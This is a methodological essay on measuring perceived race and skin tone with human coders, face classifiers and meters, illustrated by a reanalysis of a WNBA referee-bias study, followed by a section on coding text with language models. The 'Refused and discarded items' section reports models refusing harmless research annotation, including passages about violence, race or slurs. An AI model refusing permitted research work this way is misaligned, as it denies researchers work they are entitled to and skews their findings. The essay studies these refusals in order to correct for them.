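The new scale has twelve points, and researchers can merge the two lightest to recover the official eleven. Comparing the new scale with the survey's older ratings is harder. When Gordon's group scored the same photographs on both original scales, those that scored 1 on Massey-Martin scored anywhere from 1 to 3 on the Latin American palette.

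In a follow-up web survey, the General Social Survey also asked some respondents to choose their own skin colour from the palette, reasoning that they may know it better than an interviewer does. But Cook's team found that volunteers who identified as white chose lighter colours for themselves than Black volunteers with the same measured skin colour, by the equivalent of 5 to 9 points of L\*. The team also found that placing the palette on a white background instead of a grey one moved everyone's answers by about 5 points, so the design of a web page can affect the result.

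### Human judgement inside race classifiers

No instrument can measure race the way a meter measures colour. A race classifier learns only from its training labels, so its classifications depend on how people judged the training faces and how researchers combined those judgements.

In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) gave each photograph the category that at least two of its three workers chose. If all three differed, three more people judged the photograph, and the researchers dropped it if they did not agree either. The researchers then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand those that its predictions contradicted, so they did not recheck wrong labels that the model reproduced.

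This procedure makes opinion look more uniform than it is. Suppose 70 percent of people would see a certain face as white and 30 percent as Latino. The chance that at least two of three workers choose white is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78 percent. Over many such faces, a classifier would learn to give white a probability of about 78 percent. A study that records only the most likely category would then count all these faces as white. The people observers find hardest to place are also the most likely to be missing from the training photographs.

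A classifier of this kind removes the variation between individual coders and gives the same photograph the same label every time. But its labels are close to the majority opinion of the people who labelled its training data. In *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025), a study of the American women's basketball league, FairFace agreed with two human raters at kappas of 0.95 and 0.89, and the raters agreed with each other at 0.89. This is good evidence that FairFace classifies race roughly as people do.

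Different groups of labellers also produce different classifiers. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, trained classifiers on each of four collections of face photographs that all used the categories Black, East Asian, South Asian and white, then ran them all on the same faces. The classifiers agreed strongly about some people, especially those who fitted a stereotype, and disagreed about others. Among people labelled white, for example, they agreed most often about blond people. Khan and Fu conclude that each collection contains its own racial system, even though the category names match.

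The choice of software can therefore change a study's data. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tests two ready-made classifiers on the same 739 portraits. With five racial categories, FairFace matched the recorded race in 87 percent of cases and DeepFace in 70 percent. Each program gives the same results every time it runs on the same images, so two researchers who chose different programs could each rerun their own work without discovering the difference.

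Labels can also pass on errors that vary with skin tone. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examined medical photographs in which the odds that annotators had marked redness were about one-sixth as high on dark skin as on light skin, even among patients with the same disease. There was no evidence of a difference for raised bumps or scaling. Redness may be harder to see on dark skin, or the annotators may have overlooked it. In either case, a classifier trained on their labels would learn to report less redness on dark skin.

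### Which attribute a study of discrimination needs

Whether a rating is correct depends on what the study is trying to measure. The target could be self-reported race, perceived race, or skin colour measured with a meter, which involves no judgement about race. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) adds reflected race, the race people believe others see in them.

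Discrimination depends on perception. An employer who turns away an applicant acts on an impression, perhaps from a photograph or a short meeting, rather than on a census form or a meter reading. A study of that decision therefore needs perceived race or perceived skin tone, and the race gap in Cook's experiment becomes part of what the researcher wants to know. If employers also see a Black applicant as darker than a white applicant with identical skin, and treat the darker-looking applicant worse, a researcher using a meter would find no difference between the two and wrongly conclude that skin tone played no part. Abrajano and colleagues similarly object that replacing human ratings with instruments closes off questions about how people perceive skin colour and what follows from it.

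This kind of bias differs from inconsistency. If most observers rate someone's skin as darker than the meter reading, employers probably see it that way too, so the rating helps to predict how they will behave. But if two interviewers give the same Latino respondent unrelated scores, neither score helps much to predict how the next person will see that respondent. A study of discrimination should therefore keep the shared bias and reduce the noise, for example by averaging several ratings of each person.

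Abrajano and colleagues suggest averaging ratings from raters of different racial groups to learn how a person is perceived in general. But if white managers make most of the hiring decisions in a study, white raters' ratings may predict those decisions better, and the half-point difference between Black and white raters is then a finding to report.

The strongest argument against perceived measures is that the outcome may influence the perception. An interviewer who has just heard that someone is a lawyer may remember that person's skin as lighter, and the data would then seem to show that light skin leads to good jobs. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026), which follows African American siblings between 1870 and 1940, reduces the problem by using racial classifications from childhood, before the siblings had occupations or incomes of their own. The paper acknowledges that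 the family's standing could still have affected how observers saw the children.

Photographs let raters judge skin tone without knowing anything about the person's life. In Gordon's laboratory study, one group rated skin tone, and a different group judged how likely each pictured person was to suffer discrimination in hiring or arrest after a traffic stop. Most of the correlations between darker ratings and worse expected treatment were above 0.8. The second group's judgments measure what people expect to happen, which may differ from what does happen.

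For studies of discrimination, a race classifier trained on strangers' judgements is closer to the right attribute than a skin-colour meter is, although the strangers who labelled FairFace were online workers looking mostly at pictures from a photo-sharing site, not employers or voters. Lightness read from a photograph is a poor substitute for either, because it leaves out the effect of perceived race and adds the effect of the camera. It is more useful when the picture itself is the subject. In the children's books that Adukia and colleagues studied, the characters' skin is only ink on the page, so reading the pixels measures what the illustrator and printer produced. A child may still see a character drawn with Black features as darker than a white character printed in the same ink.

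## One study coded by people and by machine

Colombe, Krumer, Lavelle-Hill and Pawlowski wrote *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, the basketball study in which FairFace closely matched the human raters. They ran the same analysis of the WNBA, the American women's league, with the machine's labels and with people's. Most studies use only one or the other, so this is an unusual chance to see how much a small disagreement over labels can change a finding.

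### Fouls, referees and a news story

The study builds on *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2007), which examined the men's league. Three referees work each game, and the league assigns them without considering the players' race, so comparing players under different crews is close to an experiment. Over 13 seasons, when the number of white referees in a crew rose from zero to three, Black players received 0.12 to 0.21 more fouls per 48 minutes relative to white players, an increase of 2.5 to 4.5 percent. Pope, Price and Wolfers later found that the bias had disappeared after the finding made the news in May 2007. The think tank Brookings, in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, took this as a sign that pointing out a subtle bias can end it.

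Colombe and colleagues asked what the same publicity did in a league whose referees may not have been biased in the first place. They collected 2,359 WNBA games from 2004 to 2014, with 505 players and 69 referees, and divided them into the seasons before the news (2004–06), the seasons just after it (2007–10) and a later period (2011–14). The game records give each player's fouls and the names of the three referees, but not which referee called which foul. The analysis therefore relates a player's fouls per 40 minutes to the make-up of the whole crew:

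foul rate = α × (player is Black) × (share of the crew that is not Black) + player-season effect + game effect + controls + error

The player-season effect removes each player's usual foul rate that year. The game effect removes anything that all the players in a game shared, such as a strict crew. α measures how the remaining gap between Black and non-Black players changes with the crew's racial makeup. For example, if Black players average 4.2 fouls and the others 3.8 under all-Black crews, and the averages are 4.1 and 3.9 under crews with no Black referees, the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so α is −0.2. A positive α means that players get more fouls from referees of another race, as in the NBA study. A negative α means they get fewer, which Colombe and colleagues call overcorrection.

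### Four codings of the same people

FairFace labelled the faces in the first coding. In the second coding, two people independently marked each photograph as Black or non-Black on first impression, and a third person settled their disagreements. The third coding kept only the observations on which FairFace and the people agreed.

The fourth coding used skin lightness (L\*) instead of race. For each player in each game, the researchers took the absolute difference between her L\* and that of each of the three referees, then averaged the three differences. A player with an L\* of 45 facing referees at 60, 55 and 40 has a distance of 10. This measures a different construct, since a light-skinned Black player and a white referee can have a distance of zero even though the other codings put them in different groups.

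The table gives α for each period under the three race codings. The last row gives the change in the foul rate for each L\* point of distance. The p-value, in brackets, is the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if the true effect were zero. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The p-values marked "about" were calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

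| Coding | 2004–06 | 2007–10 | 2011–14 | Change from 2004–06 to 2007–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairFace** | 0.077 (0.713) | −0.183 (0.205) | 0.212 (0.199) | −0.258 (about 0.32) |
| **Human coders** | 0.106 (0.541) | −0.258 (0.046) | 0.218 (0.136) | −0.365 (about 0.10) |
| **Cases where both agree** | 0.236 (0.250) | −0.264 (0.063) | 0.334 (0.056) | −0.499 (about 0.05) |
| **L\* distance, per point** | −0.000 (0.963) | −0.020 (0.003) | 0.006 (about 0.4) | −0.019 (0.030) |

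None of the four codings gives clear evidence of bias before the news, and all four give a negative estimate just after it. For 2007–10, a researcher would have reported overcorrection using only the human coding but no significant effect using only FairFace.

The estimates are small with either set of labels. Players in those years averaged 4.56 fouls per 40 minutes, so replacing an all-Black crew with one that has no Black referees lowers the relative foul rate of Black players by about 4 percent with FairFace's labels and 6 percent with the human ones. The L\* estimate is per point of lightness, so it looks much smaller than these. A difference in distance of one standard deviation, about 4.3 points, goes with 0.085 fewer fouls.

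### Where the two codings part

Colombe and colleagues report "94.8% agreement" between FairFace and the human coders, but their appendix shows that this number is a kappa, not a percentage. Given the shares of Black and non-Black people in the sample, this kappa means that FairFace and the coders gave the same label to nearly 98 percent of the 574 players and referees and disagreed about roughly 14.

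The player totals hide these disagreements because those in each direction cancel out. FairFace and the human coders each counted 335 Black players and 170 others. But the players FairFace classified as Black appeared in 33,606 player-games (one player in one game), while those the human coders classified as Black appeared in 33,527, so the two lists contain different people.

FairFace coded 23 of the 69 referees as Black, and the human coders coded 27. If the human coders' 27 included all of FairFace's 23, the extra four had an average L\* of about 52, midway between the averages for the referees FairFace coded as Black (42) and the rest (60). But the published ranges imply that one of the four had an L\* of about 42, as dark as the average referee FairFace coded as Black, and another had 63, lighter than any of those referees.

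Disagreement over a referee's label matters more than disagreement over a player's, because a wrong label for a referee changes the crew's make-up by a third for all 20 or so players who took part, while a wrong label for a player affects one observation per game.

The cases where both codings agree support this. Limiting the analysis to them removed 11 percent of the observations in 2004–06, 4 percent in 2007–10 and 18 percent in 2011–14. The average number of non-Black referees per game was lower under human coding than under machine coding by 0.10, 0.03 and 0.18 in the same periods. These figures match closely, so most of the lost observations were probably games with a disputed referee. In 2007–10, more than 95 percent of the observations had the same labels under both codings, but the rest were enough to move the estimate from −0.183 to −0.258.

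Dropping disputed cases is a common way to deal with coding disagreements, but the remaining sample no longer represents the league. It leaves out the games of particular referees, those whose race strangers find hardest to judge. Dropping cases also loses information. In 2007–10 the estimate for the agreed cases, −0.264, was slightly larger in magnitude than the estimate from human coding, yet its p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.063 because the standard error, which measures an estimate's uncertainty, rose from 0.129 to 0.141. Losing 4 percent of the observations at random would have raised the standard error only to about 0.132, and the result would still have been significant, though only just.

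### Comparing estimates instead of p-values

The two p-values don't show that the human coders found an effect that FairFace missed, because each compares one estimate with zero rather than comparing the two estimates with each other. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern explained this problem in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006).

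The 95 percent confidence interval for 2007–10 runs from −0.47 to 0.10 with FairFace's coding and from −0.51 to −0.01 with human coding. The two intervals cover nearly the same range, but the human one just excludes zero. Colombe and colleagues write that the human estimate is "precise enough" to be significant, but precision is only part of the reason, since the human estimate is also farther from zero. It would have had a p-value of about 0.07 with FairFace's larger standard error, and FairFace's estimate would have had one of about 0.16 with the smaller human standard error.

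Gelman later argued, in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), that the problem goes well beyond the arbitrary line at 0.05. A p-value of 0.2 corresponds to an estimate 1.28 standard errors from zero, and a p-value of 0.005 to one 2.81 standard errors from zero. If these were two runs of the same experiment, the difference between them would be 1.53 / √2, or only 1.1 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. The WNBA study's p-values, 0.205 for FairFace and 0.003 for L\*, are almost the same pair, but the two estimates are in different units and can't simply be subtracted.

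The FairFace and human estimates are in the same units, and the difference between them is 0.075. Its standard error depends on how strongly the two estimates are correlated:

standard error of the difference = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard errors, 0.144 and 0.129, and r is the correlation between the estimates. The estimates come from the same games and mostly the same labels, so r must be high. If r were 0.9, the difference between the estimates would be 1.2 standard errors, and if r were 0.97, it would be 2, which is borderline significant. If the estimates came from separate sets of games, r would be zero and the difference would be 0.4 standard errors.

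Colombe and colleagues do not report the correlation r, so we can't tell from their figures whether the codings gave significantly different answers. The test is routine. The *suest* command in Stata, a widely used statistics program, combines estimates from the same or overlapping data and provides the missing correlation. Mize, Doan and Long describe a general method that also covers models with different independent variables, as when one model uses FairFace's labels and the other uses people's.

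Even if the difference were significant, it would be small. A gap of 0.075 amounts to one foul in about 13 full games, and that is the difference between an all-Black crew and a crew with no Black members.

The same reasoning applies to the study's main claim, that the publicity changed how referees behaved. Finding no significant effect in 2004–06 and a significant one in 2007–10 would not establish a change. Colombe and colleagues correctly estimate the change itself, shown in the last column of the table. Only the L\* estimate is significant at the 5 percent level. For the race codings, the evidence that referees changed is weaker than the 2007–10 results alone suggest.

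### A robustness check or a menu

Researchers often repeat an analysis with another reasonable measure to see whether the result holds. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) argues that such a check is informative only if it estimates nearly the same quantity as the main analysis, and proposes a measure of how far apart the two quantities may be. By that standard, the FairFace and human codings are good checks on each other. The L\* distance is a weaker check on either, because referees could respond to skin tone without responding to race, or the reverse. It is better used to study the separate question of whether referees respond to skin tone.

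All four codings give the same direction for 2007–10, which supports the finding. Such agreement on direction is common. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) re-examines published studies under many defensible versions of their analyses. For one study, 95 percent of the versions kept the published direction, but significance depended heavily on how the analyst calculated the uncertainty.

Researchers who can choose among several codings after seeing the results are more likely to report a false positive. If there were no effect and the four codings were independent, the chance that at least one would give a p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Codings of the same people overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5 percent.

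Colombe and colleagues printed every coding and began with FairFace, the one least favourable to their conclusion, but their discussion is more selective. They count the estimate for the agreed cases in 2007–10 as significant, which is true only at the looser 10 percent level. By that standard, the estimate for the agreed cases in 2011–14 (0.334, p = 0.056) is also significant, and it would mean that referees had begun to call more fouls on players of the other race. They conclude instead that bias returned to zero, which is the result under the L\* coding. Using either L\* or the agreed cases throughout would be reasonable, but their conclusion relies on the agreed cases for 2007–10 and not for 2011–14.

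Choices unrelated to coding can matter just as much. When the researchers shortened the middle period to 2007–09, so that it had three seasons like the first, the FairFace estimate went from −0.183 to −0.288. That change is larger than the one from replacing FairFace with human coders. Researchers can guard against both problems by specifying the main coding and the periods before they see any results, then reporting the alternatives as checks.

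### Weighing the case for the machine

In a footnote about the gap between FairFace and the human coders, Colombe and colleagues write that scalability, replicability and objectivity "far outweigh the potential drawbacks in this context". They add that the technology raises ethical and practical questions that need more discussion.

For the race labels, their own results support this only modestly. Scale mattered little, because there were 574 players and referees, and people labelled all of them anyway. At ten seconds a face, one person could label them all in under two hours. Anyone who runs FairFace on the same photographs will get the same labels, but a published list of the human labels would be just as easy to reuse.

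The case for the machine is stronger on objectivity. FairFace labels faces without information about what the researchers hope to find. This protects the labels from the researchers' expectations, which is useful when the labels given to a few referees can change whether the result is statistically significant, but the labels can still be wrong.

Price and Wolfers, who also worked from photographs, checked their coding of NBA referees with a former referee who knew them. Only four or so WNBA referees were disputed, so researchers could have checked those too, perhaps by asking the referees themselves. The referees' own answers are arguably what the study needs, since a theory about favouring or punishing one's own group depends on which group a referee considers her own. For players, the relevant label is the race that referees see on court. A stranger's impression of a headshot usually,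 but not always, matches these labels.

The WNBA was also an easy setting, with only two categories and few people who fall between them. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), two members of the research team and Google's Gemini model classified 300 computer-generated images using more categories. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between them and Gemini. Gemini often chose Hispanic for faces that the people called white, and the people also disagreed with each other about that category. With labels like these, the choice between human and machine coding would affect many cases.

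The argument for automation is stronger for skin tone, because human coders could not easily have placed 574 faces on a continuous scale, and their ratings would have shown the race gap that Cook's team found. But L\* also depends on the camera, which can shift it by far more than the typical difference in crew distance. Errors of this kind usually weaken an estimate, so they are unlikely to explain the significant result. The researchers also removed every pixel whose strongest colour channel was below 89 on a 0 to 255 scale, to exclude shadows. On a dark face in dim light, this filter would remove skin as well, making the face seem lighter than it is.

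## Coding text with language models, and what becomes cheaper

Text collections often contain thousands of times as many items as there were people in the basketball study (574), so a researcher who wants every item coded has to use a classifier, which is increasingly a language model.

### From a definition to a column of labels

A researcher who wants to count the hostile posts among 100,000 starts with a codebook, as she would for human coders. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, recommends defining the concept before consulting a model, so that its output does not shape the definition. People then code a small sample, the model codes the same items, and the researcher examines the disagreements. Some come from mistakes and others from gaps in the codebook, so she revises the prompt, the coders' instructions or both, and repeats the process.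 When Törnberg's team coded populism this way, comparing the coders' labels with the model's revealed rules that the coders had taken for granted because they shared a cultural background. Törnberg also warns that models can produce such convincing reasons for their labels that coders defer to them too readily.

The prompt contains the definition, the rules for hard cases and the permitted answers. For the hostile posts it might read: "Label the post hostile if it insults or threatens a person or group. Harsh criticism of a policy is not hostile. End with one word: hostile, neutral or unclear." In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), the prompt listed the categories of a human-developed codebook and asked for one category and an explanation for each message, so the counts cover only the main purpose of each message.

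The choice of model depends partly on the languages in the collection, whether confidential texts may leave the university's computers, and whether the same version will still be available in a few years. Running a model on the researcher's own machine keeps the texts private and the version available, but small models can be much weaker. Haman tested Llama 3.2 3B, which runs on an ordinary computer. It matched the reference labels on 76 percent of a balanced set of posts but recognised only 4 percent of deliberately subtle sarcastic posts. Nakamura and colleagues suggest trying several models on a pilot sample and dropping any that agree with human coders much less than the coders agree with each other.

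Lin and Zhang (2025), in *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, advise drawing two random samples of at least 100 to 200 items each, both coded by people. The researcher uses one to improve the prompt and the other to measure final accuracy, because a prompt adjusted to fit certain items will look better on those items than on the rest. These samples are too small for rare categories. If 5 percent of posts are hostile, 200 random posts contain about ten hostile ones, too few to estimate recall precisely. The study of students' messages compared the model's labels with human ones for 100 messages in each category, and kappa ranged from 0.75 to 0.91.

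A program then sends the items to the model and stores the replies. Researchers usually send one text and ask one question per request, so coding 100,000 tweets on four variables takes 400,000 requests, each repeating the instructions. Putting 25 tweets and all four questions in each request cuts the total to 4,000. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, using 3,962 tweets that trained research assistants had coded. Six of eight models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy in batches of up to 100 tweets, but two OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points in much larger batches.

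A less obvious drawback of batching is that the other texts in a batch can affect a text's label. Törnberg notes that human coders remember earlier items and their definitions drift, while a model that receives one text at a time processes each one independently. Several models classified tweets by topic more accurately in large batches, possibly because the other tweets showed how the topics differed. Researchers who use batches should therefore shuffle the texts so that one party's posts are not all grouped together.

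Finally, the program has to turn the replies into categories. If a model answers "This is rude but not hostile", a program that searches for the word "hostile" will record the wrong label. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, told models to end each reply with the category as a single word, and Pipal's team asked for a fixed format that a computer can read. Other researchers take the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, or have people read the replies. Desai and colleagues found a description of this step for only 6 of the 50 measurement tasks they examined. The step matters because some replies, such as refusals and garbled answers, will fit no category, and a program that records everything except "hostile" as "not hostile" will give them a label anyway.

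### Compared with training a classifier

To train a classifier of the older kind, researchers usually start with a smaller language model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language, and adjust it, or fine-tune it, on examples that people have labelled. Hartmann's annotators took one to two hours per 100 items. At that pace, one person would need 30 to 60 hours to label 3,000 training examples, and 2 to 8 hours to label the two samples that Lin and Zhang recommend for a prompt. If a researcher using a fine-tuned classifier changes the definition of hostility halfway through, she has to relabel the training examples, but with a prompt she can edit a sentence, run the model again and recheck a sample.

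Training a classifier still has advantages. The researcher can keep the finished classifier as a file and run it quickly on a laptop. It also assigns a category to every text, whereas a language model may refuse. Lin and Zhang, reviewing the limited research available to them, found that prompted models did not beat the best fine-tuned ones. For very large collections, Törnberg suggests combining the two methods by having a language model label part of the material and training a smaller classifier on those labels. The smaller classifier then learns the language model's errors too, including any that are more common for some kinds of text.

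### Cost, speed and accuracy

The early evidence came from comparisons with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on online platforms. In 2023 Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on tweets and news articles, at about a thirtieth of the cost. That result is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, matched 80 percent of the reference labels on Haman's balanced set, and much cheaper models have since scored higher. Crowd workers have also become a less useful comparison because some use language models themselves. Lin and Zhang cite a 2023 estimate of about 30 percent.

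Nakamura's team tried to prevent this by disabling copy and paste and screening for bots when they recruited 165 crowd workers. The workers did the same 14 political science tasks as the models and the doctoral students, and they consistently agreed with the students less than the models did.

Hartmann's study is one of the few recent ones to report both human costs and accuracy. Coders had to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to several people, to anyone of a certain kind or to one specific person. Seven linguistics students and 66 crowd workers each coded 48 comments, and more than 40 combinations of model and prompt coded the full set. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5 percent of the time. A majority vote of the students and the crowd workers who reported expertise in English was right 86.2 percent of the time, and only one person, a student with 95.7 percent, beat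 the model. Picking the best of more than 40 combinations after seeing the scores somewhat overstates the models' accuracy, but the eighth best still scored 89.7 percent.

The table compares costs. Its accuracy figures are comparable only within a study because the tasks differ in difficulty. *TACT* (2026) describes a system in which several models code the same material and researchers make the final interpretation.

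| Coder | Material | Cost per 100 items | Accuracy or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crowd workers reporting expertise in English** | Reddit comments (Hartmann) | $40.98 | 68.5% correct |
| **Linguistics students** | Reddit comments (Hartmann) | $68.75 | 80.8% correct |
| **Best language model** | Reddit comments (Hartmann) | Not reported | 94.5% correct |
| **One mid-priced model, one question per request** | Tweets, four variables (Pipal and colleagues) | About $0.34 | Baseline for the next row |
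| **Same, 25 tweets and four questions per request** | Tweets, four variables (Pipal and colleagues) | Under $0.05 | About 2 points lower at most, for most models |
| **Several models together** | Discussion threads (*TACT*) | $13.77 to $33.59 | Kappa of 0.79 to 0.85 with the researchers |

Hartmann's conclusion that students cost less than crowd workers per usable comment does not hold when both groups are counted the same way. Hartmann argues that the crowd workers really cost $93.33 per 100 usable comments, because the analysis discarded 23 of the 41 who reported expertise. The same rule removed five of the seven students, who would then have cost about $241. The rule kept only the better half of those who passed an attention check, so it would have discarded many people however well they had worked.

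At the pace of Hartmann's annotators, one person would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours to label 100,000 tweets once. A model needs seconds to minutes per item and can run continuously. At the students' rate of pay, the 400 human labels in Lin and Zhang's two larger samples would cost $275, more than five times the price of running the model on all 100,000 tweets in batches. But the cost of checking the model against human labels need not grow with the collection, so the largest projects save the most. Hartmann adds that the price of a request leaves out environmental damage and that AI companies have been selling their services at a loss.

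Evidence on accuracy is broadly favourable but uneven. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, tested GPT on more than 1,000 tasks that people had annotated and found it "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators", though Asirvatham works at OpenAI, which sells the model. *The Use of LLMs to Annotate Data in Management Research* reports that models can match or beat traditional methods at lower cost, although rewording the prompt can change the results. Haman cites a 2026 study by Goodall and colleagues in which models fell far short on ethnographic texts, even for features on which human coders agreed strongly. In Haman's own test, many models also had difficulty with sarcasm. The 59 models averaged 52 percent recognition of sarcastic criticism and at least 93 percent for each other category.

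The human annotators in Hartmann's study also helped in a way their scores do not measure, by exposing a flaw in the instructions. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, which contradicted the general rule for the generic category. Many annotators followed the general rule, and their comments led Hartmann to revise the categories. Without them, Hartmann might not have noticed the flaw. The models were better at following the instructions as written. The flaw explains little of the gap, because accepting the annotators' answers on these items raised the average score of the selected group only from 78.5 to 79.7 percent.

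### What scale permits

Coding more text is most useful for rare categories. Suppose one post in 1,000 contains a threat. A coder who reads 2,000 posts will find about two threats. If a model with a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent reads a million posts, it will find 800 of the 1,000 threats and wrongly flag about 5,000 other posts. Six in seven flagged posts would be false alarms, but people could check every flagged post in 58 to 116 hours at the pace of Hartmann's annotators. This check would not find the 200 threats the model missed. Models may also do worst on the rare cases that interest the researcher. Hartmann's best model made no errors on plural "they", by far the most common use, and did worst on "they" for one specific person.

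Large collections also let researchers compare small groups, long periods and many countries. Pipal and colleagues point to a study of negative campaigning in 18 million tweets from 19 countries, and Törnberg has traced how Swedish members of parliament talked about migration over 40 years. Asirvatham and colleagues priced the coding of 240 State of the Union speeches at 14 cents with a small model. Using data they assembled on 37,000 technologies, they also found that the usual delay between invention and adoption fell from about 50 years to about 5 over the industrial age. Many models work best in English, which can bias comparisons across languages. For example, a model that misses more attacks in Finnish than in English would make Finnish campaigns look more polite.

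At these prices, researchers can also code a collection several times, for example after changing a definition. With human coders, they often can't correct a flaw they discover late in the project.

Models can also reduce how much disturbing material people have to read. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, studied interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other violence. Three coders each spent about 12 hours on the transcripts, and the team acknowledges that this work carries an emotional burden. The models took 3.4 hours on average to list the themes. But people still have to read the samples used to check the models' coding, and models are most likely to refuse violent or hateful text.

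### Refused and discarded items

Training models to decline harmful requests sometimes makes them decline harmless ones too. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, note that models have refused research tasks because the prompt contained a racial stereotype, even when the stereotype was irrelevant. Törnberg lists radical political messages and guessing an author's gender as other likely triggers of refusal.

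In the study of violence survivors, two small Llama models from 2024 refused an average of 44 percent of requests. Descriptions of violence were the most common reason, even though the prompts said the task was research. The models also often refused passages about sex and race, which were central to the original interviews, and almost always refused passages containing a racial slur that the men used without hostility. Zhu and colleagues found no link between the refusal rate and how many of the human coders' themes the models recovered. But a theme counted as recovered even if it appeared in only one answered passage, so this is weak evidence that refusals do no harm. Larger and newer models may refuse less often.

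A much lower refusal rate can still distort a comparison. For example, two forums might each have 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are hostile. Users of the first forum write slurs, and the model refuses to label 40 percent of their hostile posts. Users of the second write milder insults, and the model refuses 5 percent of theirs. It also refuses 2 percent of the other posts in both forums and labels everything else correctly. The total refusal rates are only 5.8 and 2.3 percent. But if the researcher drops the refused posts, the measured hostile share is 6.4 percent in the first forum and 9.7 percent in the second, so the second looks about 50 percent more hostile although the true shares are equal.

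Desai and colleagues describe how published studies handled such cases. Rathje and colleagues discarded texts that triggered a content filter, as the researcher in this example did. Le Mens and colleagues repeated the request until the model gave a number. This keeps every item, but the number means little if the text contains no evidence about the concept. In a later study of political texts, Le Mens and Gallego concluded that the texts the model refused had an unclear signal or none. Leaving out such texts is reasonable if the study concerns only texts that take a position. Bisbee and colleagues, who used a model to simulate survey respondents, found that removing refusals did not change their overall results. Desai and colleagues caution that these last two findings may not hold elsewhere.

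Researchers also have to detect refusals before they can deal with them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a study in which models edited social media posts, used a second model to find refusals, which worked better than searching for keywords. The researchers then removed those cases to avoid biasing the results. Removal keeps refusal messages from being counted as edited posts, but the remaining sample contains fewer hateful posts than the original.

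Some refusals have little to do with the content. In Pipal's test, a small OpenAI model sometimes refused large batches because it treated the request as outside its intended use, and an extra instruction was added to prevent this. Such refusals do less harm if they are spread randomly across texts. For refusals that do depend on content, Argyle and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt, changing the model or fine-tuning one. Sending only the refused posts to a second model creates a new problem, because a different model would then code the most offensive posts.

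For the two forums, the simplest remedy is to have people code the 810 refused posts, which would take about 8 to 16 hours. If that is impossible, the researcher can count all the refused posts first as neutral and then as hostile, as one can with the people whose race Gilens's coders could not determine. The hostile share is then between 6.0 and 11.8 percent in the first forum and between 9.5 and 11.8 percent in the second. The ranges overlap, so the data do not show that either forum is more hostile.

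## How coding errors change a study's findings

Refusals distort a comparison when a model refuses more of one forum's hostile posts than the other's. Wrong labels can distort it too, and they are harder to notice because a mislabelled post looks like any other row in the data. The distortion depends less on how many errors a classifier makes than on how those errors are divided between the forums.

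### Errors in a measured share

Researchers often use labels to find out how common something is. The posts that a classifier labels hostile are the hostile posts it finds plus the harmless ones it flags by mistake, so

observed share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 posts from each of two groups, and 20 percent of the posts in both groups are hostile. The classifier's recall is 80 percent for both groups. Its false-positive rate is 5 percent for the first group and 15 percent for the second, whose members often insult each other in fun. The measured share of hostile posts is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 20 percent, in the first group and 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80, or 28 percent, in the second. The classifier's errors account for the entire 8-point gap.

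The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 6.8 to 9.2 points, so the researcher would report a clear difference. With only 100 posts per group, the interval would run from about −4 to 20 points, and a careful researcher would report that the data were inconclusive. With a million posts per group, it would run from 7.9 to 8.1. The interval accounts for chance variation in which posts the researcher collected but not for wrong labels, so collecting more posts makes the false gap look more certain.

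The classifier gets the first group's figure right only because its errors cancel. It misses a fifth of the hostile posts, which is 4 percent of all posts, and wrongly flags another 4 percent. With the same error rates, it would flag 35 percent of posts if 40 percent were hostile, and nearly 9 percent if 5 percent were hostile.

Error is even when recall and the false-positive rate are the same in every group. Even error cannot create a gap between groups that are alike, but it shrinks real gaps. Subtracting one group's measured share from the other's gives

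measured gap = true gap × (recall − false-positive rate)

With a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.5. The group with more hostile posts has more of them to miss, and the group with fewer has more harmless posts to flag by mistake, so the errors pull the two shares together. Random error in an outcome usually does not bias a comparison of averages. For example, a thermometer that reads a little high or low at random still gives the right average difference between two cities. But Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026) point out in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* that a yes-or-no label cannot err in this way, because a wrong "yes" is always a true "no" and a wrong "no" is always a true "yes".

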